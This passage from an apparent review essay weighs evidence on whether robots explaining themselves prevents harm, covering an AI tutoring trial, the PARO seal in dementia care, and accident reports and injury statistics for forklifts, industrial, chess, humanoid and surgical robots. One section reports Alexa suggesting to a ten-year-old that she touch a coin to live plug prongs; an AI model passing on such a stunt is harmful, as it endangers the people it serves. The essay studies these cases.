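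A large trial of AI tutoring also suggests that design can matter more than users' understanding. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey either a standard chatbot, a version designed as a tutor or no AI while they practised mathematics. Those with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. They did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely removed this harm.

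A warning might also have helped, though the trial did not test one. But pupils who do not notice that a tool is harming their learning are unlikely to ask it for an explanation.

### Companion robots and older people

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about what it is, and he considered this a reason not to make such pets. By contrast, Collins, cited by van Straten and colleagues, questions whether transparency is always desirable and wants designers to consider the possible benefits of users believing that a robot is alive. That view is at odds with the EPSRC principle against deceiving vulnerable users.

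Wendy Moyle and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Directors Association*, 2017) ran a trial of PARO, a lifelike, furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it. The trial included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, and the researchers randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group had 15-minute sessions with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. Those in the second had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic features were disabled, and those in the third had only their usual care.

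In video recordings, residents given the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those given only usual care. But the working seal's only clear advantage over the disabled one was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the three groups.

A soft toy had many of the same effects, which is evidence against the view that most of the benefit depends on the robot acting as if it were alive. This evidence is not conclusive, because a resident with dementia may also believe that a motionless toy is alive, and greater engagement may be worth having for someone who rarely speaks. The trial also did not compare residents who were told that the seal was a machine with residents who were not, so it cannot show how much benefit residents would lose by being told.

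Telling children about a robot's limitations seems to remove only part of its appeal. The University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021) quotes van Straten as saying that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limitations. She concludes that it may be possible to get the benefits of such a relationship without deceiving them. Older people without cognitive impairment may well react the same way, but it would be unwise to assume this of people who cannot remember what they were told.

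Many people would prefer machines not to pretend to have emotions. In a survey by the UK AI Security Institute, which Wachowiak and colleagues cite, 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions, and only 19% thought it acceptable. The survey does not show what people would want for a parent with dementia who finds a robot comforting.

Some false beliefs about a robot are more dangerous to a care home resident than others. Believing that a robot seal enjoys her company is unlikely, by itself, to injure her. But if she believes it will fetch a nurse when she falls, she may lie on the floor waiting instead of pressing her alarm. A care home could reasonably decide not to keep correcting the first belief, but it should correct the second. Since she may forget the correction, the staff also need to know what the robot cannot do, and the home needs another way to detect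 falls.

### Missing evidence on physical safety

None of these studies shows that explaining a robot to people at home or in school prevents injuries. The experiments with children measured trust, closeness and answers to a visual test. PARO sits on a lap or a table, and Nao is 58 cm tall, so neither is likely to hurt anyone badly. The results provide little evidence about whether a child would keep her fingers out of a robot's moving arm or an older person would step around a robot vacuum.

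Participants in the wellbeing workshops raised physical risks, such as a robot falling off a table or a child breaking it and getting hurt. Axelsson and colleagues also cite a gap in the regulation of robots in private homes. Injuries from household robots are known mainly from accident reports, which rarely let researchers compare people who understood the robot with people who did not.

Researchers could make this comparison by placing the same model of robot in many homes and switching on its signals and explanations in half of them. They would need to count trips, collisions and the times people stepped in to stop the robot, and continue for months in case people stop noticing the signals. Serious injuries would probably be too rare to compare, but trips and collisions might be common enough. In homes where someone has dementia, the researchers would also need to record whether a carer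 was present.

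## Accident and incident reports

Accident reports describe real injuries, which researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment. They seldom record what the injured person believed about the machine, so judging whether better information would have helped takes some inference. Three questions make the judgement more consistent from case to case:

1. Did the person misread the system, meaning that they were wrong about what it was doing, what it would do next or what it could not do?
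2. Did the system have the information that would have corrected them, or could it have had it, and could it have shown it?
3. Did the person have time to act on it?

If the answer to any of the three questions is no, a better signal or explanation from the system would not have prevented the harm. If all three answers are yes, it might have, but the person could still have missed or ignored it.

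Some accidents happen without any sign that the user misunderstood the robot. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a worker who was moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition robot. The controller on his waist bumped against the machine and accidentally set it in motion, and the robot pinned him to a wall. It would have stayed still if he had first put it into emergency stop.

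### A forklift that restarted by itself

The case that best supports transparency is a death at a water bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. The main account is *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), by the Washington State FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work.

The plant used driverless forklifts. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm, then restarted as soon as someone removed the obstacle. Strips of plastic torn off pallets often set off the alarm. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator reached under the raised forks to pull out one of these strips, in a spot the sensors did not cover. Once he removed the plastic, the forks came down and crushed him. The manufacturer instructed workers in its manual to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, so that the forklift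 would not move until someone reset it. The investigators call their findings preliminary.

The man probably thought the forklift had stopped when it had only paused. The alarm correctly reported an obstacle but did not indicate what the forklift would do next. The forklift could not detect him under the forks, but it could have warned him anyway, because it always restarted when its path was clear. During the alarm, it could have displayed "Restarts when clear. Press emergency stop first." He had time to act, since the forklift did not move until he pulled out the plastic.

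There are two reasons for doubt. The man may have known the rule and skipped it, as people tend to do with daily nuisances. Signs on the forklift also already warned workers not to stand beneath the raised forks.

A forklift that needed a manual reset after every obstacle would have protected him whatever he believed, but each strip of plastic would have delayed work at the plant. Schoonover and colleagues report that the programme recommended that employers use written procedures, training and spot checks, all of which rely on workers following the rule every time.

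### Workers who inspect a live machine

In November 2023 a robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot was built to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working. It grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

Police gave two accounts of why the robot crushed the worker. They at first believed that its sensor had mistaken him for a box, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. In the Associated Press report *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim quotes an unnamed police official who denied this. The official said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. Police said early evidence pointed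 to human error, though they were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed.

The answer to the second question depends on which account is right. If the sensor misidentified the man as a box, a display connected to it would have shown "Box detected", because the robot had no means of detecting its mistake. If he carried a box into the sensor's view, the robot was working normally, and a light might have reminded him that it was ready to grab. But he was there as a specialist, so he probably understood the machine better than most users would. He would also have needed the reminder before he stepped in, because he had little or no time once the robot reacted.

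In a similar accident in Japan in June 2025, an agency worker on a welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment. The robot crushed the worker, who died the following January (Shizuoka Labour Bureau, *死亡災害発生状況*, 2026). The death notice does not record what the worker expected the robot to do.

Sometimes a robot has no information about a hazard to give its users. The US public health agency CDC (1985) reported a death in which neither the robot's operator nor the other workers seemed to have recognised that the back of the robot could trap a person against a fixed pole in its work area. A robot of that period is unlikely to have had any record of the pole. The people who installed the robot could have moved the pole or painted a warning on the floor.

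### Children within reach of a robot

A chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Chess Open in July 2022. *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (Associated Press, 2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to make his move. Four adults rush in and struggle to free him.

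The officials who commented mostly blamed the boy. Sergei Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to respond. However, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) also quotes Lazarev as saying that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws". Lazarev was not neutral, because his federation had rented the robot.

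Another chess official, Sergei Smagin, gave two different explanations. The Moscow Times (2022) quotes him as saying the boy had probably broken the safety rules under time pressure without noticing. In The Washington Times (2022), he says the boy did not realise he had to wait. If the boy did not know the rule, a red light beside the board during the robot's turn could have told him. The robot's software had the information needed to control such a light. If he knew the rule and was rushing, he could easily have missed the light too. In either case, the light could have helped only if it came on before he reached out.

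In June 2026, a video went viral of a humanoid robot kicking a small boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) says that the robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and that the boy was not seriously hurt. According to Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, the boy had leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick in a martial arts show. Lim notes that robots like the G1 can perform complex programmed moves but are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them.

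It is not clear who or what was controlling the robot. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports the parents' complaint that staff were operating it. RT is a Russian state outlet, and the parents had a dispute with the staff, so the claim needs confirming. Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

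The boy almost certainly did not expect the kick to reach him. Whether the kick came from a program or an operator, the organisers could have announced it or marked on the floor how far the robot's legs would reach. The robot apparently did not detect the boy, so they could not have relied on it to warn him. Nobody can step back from a spinning kick that has already started, so the warning had to come earlier. A child of kindergarten age might not have understood it, but his parents might have. Lim also reports that in March a G1 had hurt another child at a festival in Shanxi by swinging its arm during a dance.

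Other humanoids have frightened people by malfunctioning. NDTV reports that a month before the kick, a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and began kicking at the performers around it, who backed away. An opinion column in Mint (2026) describes a humanoid at a Beijing trade show that lost its remote connection, fell on its back and kept moving until staff pinned it down to switch it off. The performers could already see the danger, and the staff in Beijing needed a switch they could reach safely. An explanation of what the robots were meant to do would not have helped anyone, because the robots were no longer doing it.

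### A voice assistant's dangerous suggestion

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge. It suggested that she plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs, which could have electrocuted her. NY1's *Amazon makes fix after Alexa suggests 10-year-old insert penny into wall outlet* (2021) reports that her mother was in the room and that the girl never tried it. Amazon said it had fixed the problem.

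International Business Times' *Amazon's Alexa 'Challenges' 10-Year-Old Girl To Touch Penny To Live Electrical Socket* gives Alexa's full reply, which began by naming the website where it had found the challenge. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021), however, the reply was reportedly based on an article warning people about such challenges. The reply named its source correctly but left out the warning, which was the only part of the article that mattered for safety.

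Nothing suggests that the girl misread anything, though another child might have assumed that a household device would only suggest something safe. The missing information was in the article, and she had plenty of time. But software that could recognise the warning could also have refused to pass on the challenge, which would have been safer, as with AI toys.

### A fault during chest surgery

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyses reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. In one report, an electronic part of a surgical robot failed during a chest operation, and the system raised an error that staff could not clear. The surgeon continued by operating the robot's camera by hand instead of switching to surgery without the robot. The operation took a very long time, and the patient lost the gas that surgeons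 pump in to make room to work and was injured.

Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to a combination of the failed part, poor training, poor troubleshooting procedures and possibly the surgeon's decision. The surgeon may have misjudged how serious the fault was. The robot had already detected the fault, so its screen could have advised switching to ordinary surgery, and the team had time to switch. This is the second case, after the forklift, in which better information could well have prevented the harm. The researchers recommend giving surgical teams fuller feedback on problems and how to deal with them.

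The information would have helped only the surgical team. The patient was the person at risk and could not have acted on any message from the robot.

### Safeguards that did not depend on understanding

Since ISO 12100 ranks information for users last, each case also needs a comparison with what safer design or a protective device could have done. The safeguards in the last column are suggestions, and only some come from the reports.

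| Case | Misread the system? | Could the system have shown what was needed? | Time to act? | Safeguard that needs no understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift, 2015 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Manual reset after every obstacle |
| Packing robot, 2023 | Unclear | Only on one account | Only before he stepped in | A gate that cuts the power when opened |
| Chess robot, 2022 | Officials differ | Yes | Only before he reached out | A grip too weak to break a finger |
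| Humanoid, 2026 | Probably | A general warning only | Only before the kick | A barrier around the show |
| Voice assistant, 2021 | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Refusing to suggest dangerous stunts |
| Surgical robot | Possibly | Yes | Yes | A backup for the failed part |

Safeguards are easy to think of after an accident, and each of these has a drawback. A gripper weak enough to be safe might drop heavy chess pieces, and a backup part can fail too. Still, the safeguards for the two children would have worked for a child of any age.

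Six cases cannot show how often information would help, because news outlets report unusual accidents, such as a robot in a clown wig kicking a child, much more readily than a warehouse worker's bruised hand.

### Injury statistics from workplaces

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in a national census of deaths at work. In 78% of them a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance, and 83% involved stationary robots. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* summarises the results.

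Unlike most end users, maintenance workers usually have training and a manual, and they work inside the guards that protect everyone else. A light that reliably shows whether a robot can still move would help them, but a way to lock off the power would help more.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing and only 14 in services and construction. The figures therefore provide very little evidence about robots in care homes or shops, and none about robots in private homes.

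*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses the written accounts in severe injury reports sent to the US workplace safety regulator. Its main recommendations are physical measures that would also have suited the chess robot: guards, collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and ways to limit finger amputations after contact.

None of these findings shows what share of injuries began with a misunderstanding. Part of the reason, according to Schoonover and colleagues, is that the US has no standard codes for robot injuries and its injury databases do not record in detail how each injury happened. Investigators in Washington State find cases by keyword search.

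### Statistics on surgical robots

Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports on surgical robots in MAUDE for 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths and 1,391 of injuries. They read 410 injury reports from before 2013 and sorted them by the cause given.

| Cause given | Injury reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | 254 | 62.0% |
| No cause available | 77 | 18.8% |
| Mistake by the surgeon or staff | 29 | 7.1% |
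| Patient's position, or burns near the incisions | 26 | 6.3% |
| Risks of surgery or the patient's history | 16 | 3.9% |
| Stray current or electric shock | 8 | 2.0% |

In a later study of robot-assisted hip replacements, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) similarly found that hardware failures during surgery made up 304 of 546 events (55.7%).

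If every mistake by a surgeon or nurse came from misreading the robot, misunderstanding would account for about 7% of the injuries in the table. The share could be higher, since a malfunction can injure a patient partly because the team does not know how to respond, as in the chest operation. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that injuries often had several causes, but the table lists only one per report.

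Other sources put the share of human error much higher. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a study of 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecological surgery, also from MAUDE, which attributed 21% to operator error and 14% to technical failure, and judged the rest not directly related to the robot. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 US malpractice cases and concluded that most claims concerned human error, not device malfunction.

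Much of the difference probably comes from who describes the event. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the MAUDE reports. They have to report serious injuries and deaths linked to their devices, but a surgeon's mistake is less likely to reach the database. A malpractice case usually starts with a complaint about a surgeon or hospital. In one case that Keenan and colleagues list, a robot arm moved spontaneously and cut a patient's liver. The claim, which ended in a $700,000 settlement, alleged both a malfunction and improper use, so the cause could be recorded as either.

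The malpractice cases also contain rare evidence about what patients knew. About 31% of them involved a lack of informed consent, which Keenan and colleagues say seems to come from patients not fully understanding the risks or how experienced their surgeon was with the robot. Such a patient might have chosen another surgeon if she had known. Information about the surgeon's experience has to come from the hospital, because no display on the robot would provide it.

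### What the reports leave out

Most accident reports omit how often people used the system safely. Smagin said the injury in Moscow was the first in the chess robot's 15 years of playing people. One broken finger is a high injury rate if the robot played 1,000 games in that time, and a very low one if it played a million.

Surgery is an exception because the manufacturer publishes the number of operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues estimate 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures since 2007. Even this figure is uncertain, because individual hospitals have reported malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, about six times the rate in MAUDE.

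Most near misses go unrecorded. The public knows about Alexa's suggestion because the girl's mother posted it on Twitter. Employees at the bottling plant said loose plastic often set off the alarms. Other workers may well have pulled it out without pressing the emergency stop and walked away unhurt. Each time would have strengthened the belief that a forklift was safe to approach while its alarm was sounding, and nobody would have had a reason to report it.

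The term "human error" also does not distinguish between a worker who ignores a clear warning and a child who never got one, though the difference matters for transparency. People can be quick to blame the child too. NDTV quotes a social media user who said it was the boy's own fault that the humanoid kicked him, because everyone else had moved.

To tell the two apart, investigators need to find out what the machine was showing at the time and what the person already knew about it. The forklift report goes further than most. It describes the alarm, the signs and the instruction in the manual, but does not record whether the man had read the manual or been told what was in it.
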